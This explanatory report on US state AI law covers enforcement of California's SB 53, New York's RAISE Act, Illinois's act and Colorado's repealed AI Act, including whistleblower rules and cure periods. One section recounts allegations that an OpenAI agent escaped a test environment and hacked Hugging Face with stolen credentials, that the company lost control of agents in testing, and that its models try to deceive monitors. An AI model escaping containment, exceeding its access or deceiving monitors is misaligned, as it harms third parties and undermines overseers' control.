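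Both bodies were still hiring in late 2026. The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit will also help investigators elsewhere in her office, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A dedicated unit removes one common objection to exclusive enforcement, that a general-purpose office will neglect a technical law. But the act does not require the unit, so the state could easily close it.

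Illinois relies on its emergency management agency instead of a financial regulator. Unlike the attorneys general of California and New York, its attorney general will have a redacted copy of each yearly audit to use as evidence.

### Employees who can sue for themselves

SB 53's whistleblower protections are an exception to enforcement by the attorney general alone. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this.

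Suppose a safety tester tells the attorney general that her company promised to ask 500 test questions but asked only 200, and the company fires her. She can sue the company herself. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyer's fees.

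She can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, such as one giving her job back. The court must consider whether her firing would discourage colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. These protections are strong compared with the rest of the act, and they apply against every frontier developer, including those too small for SB 53's civil penalty.

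The tester cannot make the company ask the other 300 questions. Her suit is about her job, and only the attorney general can seek a penalty for violating the framework. Her case could still put the company's testing records before a judge, and journalists and rival companies might then read about them.

An earlier version of this protection covered contractors, according to the Assembly committee, but the final act does not. The tester could not use it if she worked for an outside laboratory that the developer had hired. Nor can an employee whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents, though an older California law protects employees generally when they report legal violations.

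Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. New York's act, unlike the Illinois Act, has no whistleblower protections, but the state's general whistleblower law lets workers, including many independent contractors, sue over retaliation for reporting a substantial danger to public safety.

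### The case against OpenAI

The lawsuit that comes closest to enforcing a frontier law relies on older statutes. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agent had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

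California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. Bonta sued on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also alleges that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had answered the subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

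OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson promising to keep working "constructively" with the attorney general. OpenAI also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

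The caption of the complaint lists the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or interferes with the community as a whole. It does not list SB 53, although some of the allegations would fit that act, such as misleading statements about safeguards and failures to follow OpenAI's own policies. SB 53 would have offered Bonta a limited penalty and no clear way to change how OpenAI tests its models. The older laws let a judge order changes, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the challenged practices.

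The hack may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either. The harm would also have to be vastly greater to meet the definition of a catastrophe. The hack could still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive their monitors, but breaking out through a software flaw is not clearly deception. A late amendment to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. If the law had required OpenAI to report each loss of control, Bonta might not have needed a subpoena to learn how many there were.

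California's experience so far is therefore poor evidence about exclusive enforcement under SB 53, but better evidence that the clause preserving other law is useful. Without that clause, OpenAI could have argued that SB 53 was the state's only remedy for dangerous conduct by a frontier developer.

### When there are many victims

The best argument for letting private individuals enforce a discrimination law is that an attorney general cannot investigate every employer. In the Denver example, 60 of 600 applicants advanced. If men and women had advanced at the same rate, 30 women would have advanced instead of 15. The 15 who lost a chance at an interview have a stronger interest in the case than any official, and a court could use the employer's records to identify the group they belong to.

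When only an attorney general can enforce a law, the state can win more money than private lawyers do, but the first suit may take years to come and the victims may receive none of the money. Illinois and Texas laws on biometric data, such as scans of faces and fingerprints, are an example. Illinois has let people sue under its law since 2008. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action there, and many of the users who filed claims received several hundred dollars each. Texas has had a similar law since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it, and the first suit came in 2022. Facebook's parent company, Meta, later paid Texas $1.4 billion, which went to the state.

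The Illinois law also shows the scale of liability businesses fear. In 2023 the state's highest court held that a company could owe damages for every scan rather than for every person. White Castle, a restaurant chain whose employees scanned their fingerprints at work, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Legislators changed the rule the following year. A Colorado employer that faced liability on that scale for a badly worded notice might well have stopped using AI in hiring, even where the tool was fairer than its recruiters.

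These arguments favor a mixture of private and public enforcement, which Colorado did not try. An applicant knows whether an employer explained a rejection, so she could reasonably enforce her own right to an explanation, with damages limited to her actual loss. An official who can compare many companies is better placed to judge whether a risk-management program was adequate, because that question concerns the whole company. The older discrimination laws, which Colorado left unchanged, already let applicants sue over the most serious wrong, discrimination itself.

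### When nobody has been hurt yet

Enforcement by the attorney general alone suits the frontier AI laws better than the algorithmic discrimination laws, because most of the violations the frontier laws penalize have no particular victim. If a developer skips 300 test questions and no harm results, no one could sue under a private right of action that required an injury, even though enforcement could do the most good at that point.

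A legislature could still let private parties sue without showing an injury. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law on toxic chemicals, lets anyone sue in the public interest over a missing warning if public prosecutors don't act first, and gives them a quarter of the penalty. Under a similar rule, the Midas Project could have taken its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex to court instead of waiting for the attorney general to respond, and a judge might have settled what OpenAI's framework meant.

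But Proposition 65 has also produced a steady business in lawsuits over minor omissions, and warnings so common that many shoppers ignore them. Private enforcers of frontier AI laws would see only redacted documents, so they would tend to sue over omissions in the documents rather than dangers in the models. Their suits would also give developers another reason to promise as little as possible in their frameworks. An official with access to confidential reports can better judge whether a departure from a framework is harmless or serious, and can keep details of a weapon out of the court file.

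The main danger of a single enforcer is that it may do nothing. AI companies pay a great deal of tax in California and lobby heavily, and an attorney general who wants to be governor may not want them as enemies. Bonta's suit against the best-known of them suggests that these pressures do not always prevent action. From January 2027, the attorneys general of New York and Illinois will also reduce the risk somewhat, because each can act against a developer that operates in their state, whatever California does. Applicants in Denver would have had no such backup, since only Colorado's attorney general could have enforced Colorado's act.

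If a catastrophe happens, the victims will be as easy to identify as rejected applicants, and the case for private suits will be much stronger. The families of 60 people killed with a nerve agent, for example, could already sue for negligence. A right to sue under SB 53 would help them if the developer had broken its own framework, because they would not have to argue about what a careful company would have done. It would not help them if the developer had followed a weak framework.

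Two smaller changes would probably achieve more than private suits before a catastrophe occurs. States could require the agencies that receive incident reports to send them to the attorney general within a few days. They could also let the attorney general ask a judge to order a developer to follow its framework before it releases a model. Colorado's consumer law would have allowed a similar request for a hiring tool.

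## Cure periods

A cure period protects a company that fixes a violation within a fixed time after official notice, while a discover-and-cure defense protects one that fixes a violation it found itself. Colorado switched between the two as it rewrote its AI law. California, New York and Illinois included neither in their frontier AI laws.

Suppose the hospital group in Denver forgets to tell its 600 applicants about the ranking tool. With a cure period, it could wait until the attorney general wrote to it, then notify the applicants and owe no penalty. With a discover-and-cure defense, it would be protected only if its own checks had revealed the mistake. The defense therefore gives a company a reason to look for its own violations instead of waiting for a letter.

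### Cure periods in state privacy laws

Cure periods became common in state privacy laws, and some of those laws let them expire. California's 2018 privacy act gave businesses 30 days to cure, but a 2020 ballot measure ended this right in 2023. Virginia's 2021 law has a permanent 30-day period. Colorado's 2021 privacy act gave companies 60 days, but only until January 1, 2025. Connecticut's 2022 law gave them 60 days through the end of 2024, and since then has let the attorney general decide case by case whether to offer a chance to cure.

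The rationale for a temporary cure period is that most early violations are honest mistakes about a new law. That is less likely to be true once companies have had a year or two to learn the rules, and a permanent right to cure then mainly helps companies that wait for a warning before complying.

### Colorado's three versions

The bill that the Colorado General Assembly received in April 2024 followed Connecticut's pattern. From July 2025 through June 2026, prosecutors who thought a chance to cure was "warranted" would have had to send the company a notice and wait 60 days before suing. From July 2026, they could have considered six factors in deciding whether to offer a cure: the number of violations, the company's size and complexity, the nature and extent of its business, the likelihood of injury to the public, the safety of persons or property, and whether human or technical error had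 probably caused the violation. Connecticut's privacy law has almost the same list in the same order, which is further evidence that the clause came from Connecticut.

The introduced bill also had a discover-and-cure defense. To use it, a company had to invite feedback from deployers or users, and discover the violation through that feedback or through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Within 60 days of discovering the violation, the company had to cure it, notify the prosecutors and give them evidence that it had mitigated any harm.

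The final act dropped the cure period and made the defense easier to use in most respects. It extended the defense to violations that companies discovered through an internal review, and removed the 60-day limit and the requirements to give notice and show evidence of mitigation. A company still had to follow recognized risk-management standards. Because the act did not define "cure," if the hospital group had found the gap between 15 and 5 percent in its yearly review, it could have argued that fixing the tool was enough, even if it never contacted the women it had wrongly passed over. It would still have had to report the discrimination to the attorney general.

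Rice points out that the Colorado ADMT Act removes the affirmative defense and adds a 60-day right to cure. This right is also temporary. For any action brought before January 1, 2030, the attorney general must first give notice and 60 days to cure if a cure "is deemed possible," according to *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the act. *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, adds that companies do not get the 60 days for known or repeated violations.

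The return to a cure period makes sense because the new act has no duty of reasonable care and requires no risk-management program, so most violations will be missing notices, explanations or documents. If the hospital group failed to explain its decisions to the 540 people it rejected, it could send them the explanations within the 60 days. Some of them will have taken other jobs by then, but a lawsuit would not get them the explanations any sooner.

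### Texas's cure period

Texas's HB 149, as enacted, requires the attorney general to notify a company in writing of the provisions it has allegedly violated and to wait 60 days before suing. To avoid the suit, the company must cure the violation, state in writing that it has done so, supply supporting documents, and change its internal policies as needed to prevent another violation. The right to cure has no end date.

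Digital Policy Alert's *Legislature adopted Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill (HB 149)* describes the cure period as available for violations that can be remedied. The act sets much higher penalties for violations that a court finds incurable.

A right to cure fits awkwardly in a law against intentional discrimination. If the manager in Houston secretly set a hiring tool to reject everyone over 50, the employer could reset the tool, send the attorney general its paperwork and argue that it had cured the violation, even though the applicants would still have lost their chance at the job. A court might decide that an employer cannot cure discrimination once someone has lost a job because of it, but the act does not settle the point.

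| Provision | Who must find the violation | Time to cure | When the provision ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced Colorado bill, cure period | The state | 60 days after notice | June 30, 2026, then optional |
| Introduced Colorado bill, defense | The company | 60 days after discovery | No end date |
| Colorado AI Act, defense | The company | No limit stated | No end date |
| Colorado ADMT Act, cure period | The state | 60 days after notice | January 1, 2030 |
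| Texas HB 149, cure period | The state | 60 days after notice | No end date |

### What the frontier laws have instead

California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act, and the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed have no cure period, so the attorney general in each state can sue over a violation that the developer has already fixed. The attorney general may instead send a warning letter and drop the matter if the developer responds well, but the developer has no right to this.

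All three laws are lenient in smaller ways. For example, their bans on misleading statements exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a developer reports, after careful testing, that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, and an outside chemist later shows that it can. The developer has not violated the ban. A developer that sincerely believed the same thing after asking the model three questions would probably not be exempt, because its belief was not reasonable.

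Unlike a cure, this exception depends on what the developer knew when it made the statement, not on what it did afterward. The laws do not explicitly require the developer to correct an honest mistake, but it could not repeat the statement in good faith after hearing from the chemist. The exception covers only statements. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a good-faith reading of an ambiguous framework could protect OpenAI from a claim that it had misdescribed its compliance, but not from a claim that it had violated the framework.

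A developer may also amend an incident report when it learns more, so it can meet a 72-hour deadline with the few facts it has and correct them later. Amending a report does not excuse filing the first one late.

Finally, the penalty must reflect the severity of the violation. The three laws set a maximum penalty but no minimum, so a court could impose a token amount for a trivial mistake. They do not list what makes a violation severe. A developer could argue for a smaller penalty because it fixed the problem quickly, but a court might not agree.

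New York and Illinois come closest to a cure period because they require notice and a hearing before imposing daily fines over disclosure statements. If a developer misses New York's deadline of January 1, 2027, gets a notice on January 20 and files on January 25, the fine stops growing. The agency could still fine the developer about $24,000 for the days it missed, whereas under a true cure period it would owe nothing.

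Illinois also delays many of its main duties until 2028, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes. The delay gives companies time to learn the rules before they face penalties, as a temporary cure period does, but unlike a cure period, it does not excuse anyone who is still unprepared when the duties begin.

### Three violations by a large frontier developer

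Suppose a frontier law gave large developers 60 days to cure any violation after notice, with no exception for known or repeated ones. How well this would work depends on the violation:

| Violation | Would a cure undo the harm? | Would developers still have a good reason to comply on time? | Would the state save money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a transparency report a week late | Mostly | Only with a shorter, one-time cure | Yes |
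| Not reporting a loss of control | No | No | Very little |
| Releasing a model without a promised safety test | Only if the model proves safe | No | Some |

If a developer releases a model on March 1 but doesn't publish the required report until March 8, customers and researchers can't read its summary of the risks for a week. Some customers may adopt the model during that week, but everyone can read the summary afterward. The developer would already have cured the violation by the time the attorney general could send a notice, so a lawsuit would cost the state a lot and achieve little.

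A 60-day right to cure would still weaken the deadline. A developer in a hurry could release the model without a report, wait for a notice and publish the report on the 60th day, when customers might already be using a newer model. A ten-day cure period, available once, would let a developer that was a week late avoid a penalty, while giving others little reason to wait. Colorado's exception for known violations would also help, since a developer knows when it has released a model without a report.

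Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose escaped agent injured a hospital patient, tells no one. Four months later an employee informs the attorney general, who sends a notice. The developer files its report on the last day of the cure period, about six months after the incident.

That report would be nearly useless as a warning, because officials needed it while the agent could still injure other patients. The 60 days alone are 20 times as long as the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. The state would save little money because it would still have to investigate what happened. The effect on incentives would be worse, since a developer could hide every incident until someone else revealed it and report it only then.

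A discover-and-cure defense would work better here. If a developer's safety team realizes in June that it should have reported an incident in April, the developer's lawyers may advise it to stay silent, because under the current laws a late report is also an admission that it missed the deadline. A law could set a much smaller penalty for a developer that reports late but before the state or the press finds out. Colorado's introduced bill is a better model than the final act, because the bill required notice to the state and evidence that the company had mitigated the harm. The reduction should not be available to a developer that deliberately hid the incident, because people could get hurt while it decided whether to report.

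Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model for help with biological weapons, then releases one without the test because a competitor is about to launch. After receiving a notice of violation, the developer runs the test. If the model passes, the public was lucky, and the late test has repaired most of the damage. If the model fails, the developer can remove it from its own servers but can't take back what people have already learned from it. If the developer published the weights, it can't withdraw the model at all.

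A right to cure would make that gamble more attractive, because the developer would gain weeks of sales and would have to run the test only if someone noticed it was missing. The state would avoid a trial but would need experts to check that the late test was done properly.

The developer might try to cure the violation by deleting the promise from its framework, then claim that it no longer breaks its own rules. A cure clause for frontier developers would have to rule this out and should require the developer to suspend access to the model until the model passes the test.

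### The industry's argument and the reply

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for at least 60 days to cure violations of SB 53 and wanted the law to focus on "compliance and not punishment." In their joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, they objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error." They also wanted the state to pursue only material failures and argued that a developer may not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days.

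The best argument for cure periods is that a company can break a new and vague law by accident. SB 53 does not define how much detail a framework needs, and a developer that guesses wrong may be willing to add more. California's experience with privacy law also suggests that cure notices work. In July 2021, the state's attorney general announced that 75 percent of the businesses that had received notices had complied within 30 days. The rest were either still within the period or under investigation. Notices also suit an office with a small staff, which can send many of them with the resources one lawsuit would take.

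But that figure covers only businesses the state had caught, and a right to cure also affects those it has not. Suppose a transparency report costs $300,000 to prepare, and a developer that skips it has a 50 percent chance of getting caught. Without a cure period, and with the maximum penalty, skipping the report costs an average of $500,000, so the developer saves money by complying. With a cure period, it has to prepare the report only if it is caught, so skipping costs an average of $150,000. The developer may still comply to protect its reputation, but the law would no longer give it a financial reason to.

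The letter also overstates the danger of a paperwork error. The $1 million penalty is a maximum, and the version of SB 53 that the letter addressed already tied the amount to severity. That version let developers amend their incident reports, so the complaint about unknown facts is a weak argument for 60 more days.

The case for a cure period also depends on the kind of company being regulated. A privacy or discrimination law may apply to thousands of small businesses that have no lawyer on staff and often first learn of a violation from a warning. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, which have the resources to review the law before they release a model. For them, a short, one-time cure for late or incomplete documents would address the fair part of the industry's complaint. The cure should not cover missed incident reports or skipped tests.

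## Why Colorado dropped devices that the frontier laws kept

Colorado repealed its AI act in the same year that New York and Illinois settled the final terms of their frontier laws. Colorado's replacement law and the three frontier laws all lack a general duty of reasonable care. They differ mainly in that large frontier developers must have a risk-management program, while Colorado's employers, banks and landlords no longer need one. The most likely reason is that the frontier laws regulate a few rich companies that already had such programs, whereas Colorado's act would have made thousands of organizations create them. A federal lawsuit probably sped up the repeal, but the state had been moving toward it for two years.

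### From the signing to the repeal

When Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and said legislators should amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A year later the legislature had not amended the act, and Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, a U.S. senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver asked legislators to delay it until January 2027.

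Legislators could not agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session. Polis called a special session that August, partly to deal with the act, but legislators agreed only to postpone it to June 30, 2026. On March 17, 2026, a working group that included lawmakers, state officials, businesses and consumer advocates published a proposal that removed bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk, and relied on notices to consumers instead. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that even the group's members thought the proposal needed more work.

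On April 9, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the 2024 act. It argued that the act would force developers to change their models' answers to suit the state's views, in violation of the First Amendment. It also argued that the act burdened business in other states, was too vague, and denied people equal protection of the law.

The U.S. Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) describes this as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which had singled out Colorado's act as burdensome. The judge admitted the department the same day because a 1964 civil rights law lets the federal government join any equal-protection case that it certifies as important to the public.

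The department argued that the act would itself cause discrimination, because a company that found a disparity in its results would fear liability and adjust its system by race or sex until the disparity disappeared. The hospital group in Denver could have done this by adding points to every woman's score. But it could also have asked the software firm to stop penalizing gaps in employment, which would have changed the rule for men and women alike. The department's argument is therefore stronger where a company has no neutral way to reduce a disparity. The plaintiffs objected more directly to the act's exception for systems that widen an applicant pool to increase diversity, which openly allowed some unequal treatment.

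Weiser did not oppose the department's entry into the case. On the day it joined, he and xAI asked the court to suspend the case, and he agreed not to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished making rules. The court approved a pause on April 27.

Senate Bill 26-189 appeared four days later. It passed the House by 57 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that "everybody lost and everybody won." At the signing, he described the 2024 act, which he had also sponsored, as "pretty aggressive" to CBS News.

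### Where the lawsuit stands

The case is still open, and no court has ruled on whether either act is constitutional. The court's docket as of November 16, 2026, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, shows no motion from xAI for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The latest entries, from October 2, concern a lawyer's withdrawal.

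The April order gave xAI 28 days to file that motion, but lawyers disagreed about when the 28 days began. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the signing of the new act and expected a motion by June 11. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) tied the deadline to the end of the attorney general's rulemaking. The second reading fits the order's wording better, and it would explain why the docket contains no motion.

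The order may also delay enforcement of the Colorado ADMT Act. It bars the attorney general from investigating or suing over any violation of that act, or of the 2024 act it replaced, that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. This protection is not limited to xAI. Suppose the attorney general adopts final rules on December 15, xAI files its motion on January 12, and the court rules on March 1. If the hospital group sent applicants no notices in January or February, it would have broken the Colorado ADMT Act, but the attorney general could not investigate or sue over those violations.

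The new act will be harder for xAI to challenge in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the repeal may have made some or all of the original claims moot, leaving a court nothing to decide on them. The new act also excludes a chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits such use. xAI could probably keep its chatbot, Grok, outside the act this way, and would then struggle to show that the act harms it.

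### What replaced the 2024 act

The Colorado ADMT Act keeps most consumer rights but removes most of the work companies would have had to do before anyone complained.

| Subject | Colorado AI Act | Colorado ADMT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty, but older discrimination laws still apply |
| Managing risk | Program and yearly impact assessments | Neither |
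| Telling the state | Report of discovered discrimination | No report |
| Protection for companies | Presumption and affirmative defense | Temporary right to cure |
| Notice before a decision | Description of the system and its purpose | Notice that the company uses such a system, which it may post publicly |
| After a rejection | Principal reasons, correction and appeal | Description of the tool's role, correction and human review |
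| Small deployers | Partly exempt | No exemption based on size |

Suppose the hospital group rejects a woman whom the ranking tool placed 200th. Within 30 days, the group must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It might write that the tool ranked all the applications and that recruiters read only the top 60. The 2024 act would also have required the group to give its principal reasons, but Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) points out that the new law drops this requirement. She might never learn that a gap in employment lowered her score, unless the attorney general's rules require a fuller explanation.

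She can ask the hospital group to correct a wrong date in her employment history, but not to change the score. She can also ask for a review by someone with the training and authority to overturn the decision. That person must consider the available primary evidence, such as her application, and may not simply accept the tool's ranking.

The group must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," a phrase the act does not define. If 100 of the 540 rejected applicants asked for a review and each took half an hour, the group would need 50 hours of staff time. A large employer could hardly call that unreasonable, but it might call the work unreasonable if all 540 asked.

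The act also omits legal services, which the 2024 act included, and adds a long list of exceptions for routine tasks, fraud prevention and other uses. Davis Polk argues that it is broader in one respect, because it covers decisions that relate to someone's access to a job or service even if they don't significantly affect that access. For three years, companies must keep records that show they complied, but these need not include any test for bias.

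### The votes and the companies' positions

The frontier laws also passed easily. The New York Senate approved the original RAISE Act 58 to 1 in June 2025, and the Illinois House approved its own act 110 to 0. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act less than two months after Polis signed the repeal.

These margins show that members of both parties will vote for AI laws with modest duties. New York's vote shows support for a stricter duty as well, since the original RAISE Act still included the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The margins do not show that legislators cared more about catastrophes than about discrimination, because Colorado's replacement passed almost as easily.

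The companies that the frontier laws regulate did not oppose them as a group. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen it a year later. In Colorado, tech firms, venture capitalists and business leaders objected to the 2024 act, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026). The state's technology association supported replacing the act.

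### A few developers or thousands of organizations

Colorado's act would have applied to nearly every kind of organization that makes important decisions about people. Witnesses at the Senate committee's hearing on the replacement bill included representatives of hospitals, school executives, teachers, emergency doctors and the consumer data industry, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). By contrast, probably fewer than a dozen companies qualify as large frontier developers.

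No one has published a reliable estimate of what the programs would have cost in Colorado, but an invented example shows why the number of companies matters. If 5,000 organizations each spent $20,000 a year on programs and assessments, the total would be $100 million. If eight frontier developers each spent $2 million on their frameworks, the total would be $16 million, and each would spend at most 0.4 percent of its revenue. Legislators would also have many more organizations complaining to them in the first case.

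Keeping the devices would also have meant more work for the state. For the new act's first budget year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 and assumed it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That much extra staff time is enough to check whether a company sent a notice, but not to judge thousands of risk-management programs.

The new act contains some evidence against this explanation, because it drops the partial exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees (Alston & Bird, 2026). Legislators worried mainly about small organizations would have kept it. Small employers now have the same duties as large ones, though those duties are much lighter than before.

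Colorado could also have limited the programs to large companies. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, whose main requirements start on the same day as the Colorado ADMT Act, require risk assessments but leave out most small businesses. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) puts the revenue threshold at about $28 million, although a business can also be covered because it handles a lot of personal data. The number of regulated organizations is a good reason for Colorado to reduce the burden, but it does not explain why a hospital group with 8,000 employees no longer needs an impact assessment.

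### Programs that already existed

The frontier laws more likely kept their programs because developers had written the programs first, so companies such as Anthropic could comply mostly by revising documents they already had. Such a law also binds competitors that had promised less, which gives a company with a good program a reason to support the law.

Many of Colorado's deployers would have had to create a review process for the first time. An employer often buys a ranking tool because no one on its staff could build or test one, and the act would have made that employer responsible for reviewing the tool's discrimination risks every year. Some larger companies already review their AI systems, and Alston & Bird expects that they may continue without a legal requirement.

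Existing practice made the frontier laws easier to pass, but legislators were willing to go somewhat beyond it. The main example is the Illinois audit, which was not an established practice and will require developers to pay outsiders to inspect confidential records. Even so, no member of the Illinois House voted against it. The audit may have met little resistance because it does not start until 2028 and mainly checks whether a developer kept its own promises. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports was also new.

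### Disclosure or a duty to prevent harm

For both kinds of law, legislatures approved a duty of care, a broad duty to prevent harm, and governors objected to the bills that contained it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten, and Polis spent two years asking for changes to Colorado's act. The laws that survived rely more on disclosure.

This pattern is strong evidence that such a duty is politically fragile whatever harm it addresses. Governors may be more sensitive to it because companies threaten to move jobs elsewhere, and voters are more likely to blame a governor than a single legislator if the jobs leave. On the day he signed the replacement, Polis signed another law that requires state agencies to review their rules every five years. Speaking about that law, he called for "the minimum amount of regulation to achieve the best outcome," quoted in CBS News' *Colorado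 governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

The distinction between disclosure and prevention does less to explain what happened to the programs. An impact assessment is mostly a document, and Colorado could have kept it while dropping the duty of care. A frontier AI framework goes beyond disclosure because the developer must do what it promises. If legislators had simply preferred disclosure, Colorado might have required employers to publish the shares of men and women who advanced, but the new act does not even require them to calculate those figures.

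### The constitutional threat

The equal-protection lawsuit against Colorado's act posed a risk that the frontier laws mostly avoid. Such a claim needs a rule that treats people differently by race, sex or a similar trait, and a law about nerve agents and models escaping human control contains no such rule. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that the replacement bill omits the diversity provision the Justice Department had challenged, so the case may have influenced what legislators removed.

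Colorado would very likely have rewritten the act in some form without the lawsuit, because the working group had proposed removing the audits three weeks before xAI sued, and Polis had wanted changes since 2024. The Justice Department entered the case less than three weeks before the session ended. This probably made legislators more willing to compromise, because failing to pass a new law would have left them defending the old act in court. The influence of federal hostility on the working group is harder to rule out, because that hostility had begun earlier, with the December executive order.

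The frontier laws could also face a constitutional challenge. They require companies to publish statements about risk, which a company could call compelled speech. The closest test so far is xAI's other lawsuit, against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A federal district court refused to block that law, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The refusal is a good sign for the frontier laws, but the compelled speech argument may be stronger against them because a framework contains more of a company's own judgments than a description of its data does.

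### Lobbying

Industry pressure certainly contributed to the repeal. Business groups opposed Colorado's act for two years, won a delay and then a much weaker law, and have kept up the pressure since. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Weiser to postpone duties under the new rules until at least 12 months after their publication or to provide a grace period (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber also finds parts of the lighter regime unworkable, so its members' complaints about the 2024 act deserve some skepticism.

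But the industry also lobbied against the frontier laws, and helped remove the duty of care, cut the penalties and narrow the incident reports. Leading the Future, a political group funded by technology investors and an OpenAI executive, campaigned against congressional candidate Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. Lobbying therefore explains why both kinds of law became weaker, but not why the frontier programs survived, unless one adds that the developers were divided and that the programs put little burden on them.

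The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability rights coalition testified for the Colorado ADMT Act, so business did not impose it over united opposition. Consumer Reports and several labor groups asked for amendments, and the committee's record lists no witness as opposed. The supporters' testimony is weak evidence that they thought the new act was better, since the alternative may have been another delay or a defeat in court.

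### Virginia's veto as a check

Virginia's experience suggests that Colorado's retreat was not exceptional. In early 2025 the Virginia legislature narrowly passed HB 2094, which followed Colorado's model. The bill imposed a duty of reasonable care, required a risk-management policy and impact assessments, included a presumption in favor of companies that followed NIST or ISO standards, and left enforcement to the attorney general alone. It covered fewer systems than Colorado's act because it applied only to AI systems whose output was the principal basis for a decision.

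Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill in March 2025. He argued that it would discourage investment and new jobs and be especially hard on small firms and start-ups, and that existing laws already prohibited discrimination. Polis, a Democrat, had expressed similar worries about innovation.

Virginia's veto came more than a year before xAI's lawsuit and about nine months before the executive order, so a law of this kind could fail without either. The veto fits better with the cost to many companies, the objection to a broad duty and the influence of business. Virginia is an imperfect comparison, because the vote was close and largely along party lines, and a different governor might have signed the bill. But Connecticut's bill also stalled, and Texas cut its own down to a ban on intentional discrimination, so Colorado was unusual in having enacted the full set of devices.

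### Lost protections or an unworkable law

EPIC counts the duty of care, the programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general among the "important safety and testing requirements" that Colorado gave up. The Denver example supports this criticism. Each rejected woman sees only her own result, so she cannot tell that 15 percent of men and 5 percent of women advanced. The hospital group could calculate these rates in an afternoon, but the law no longer requires it to. A notice helps women who already suspect discrimination more than women who have no reason to suspect it.

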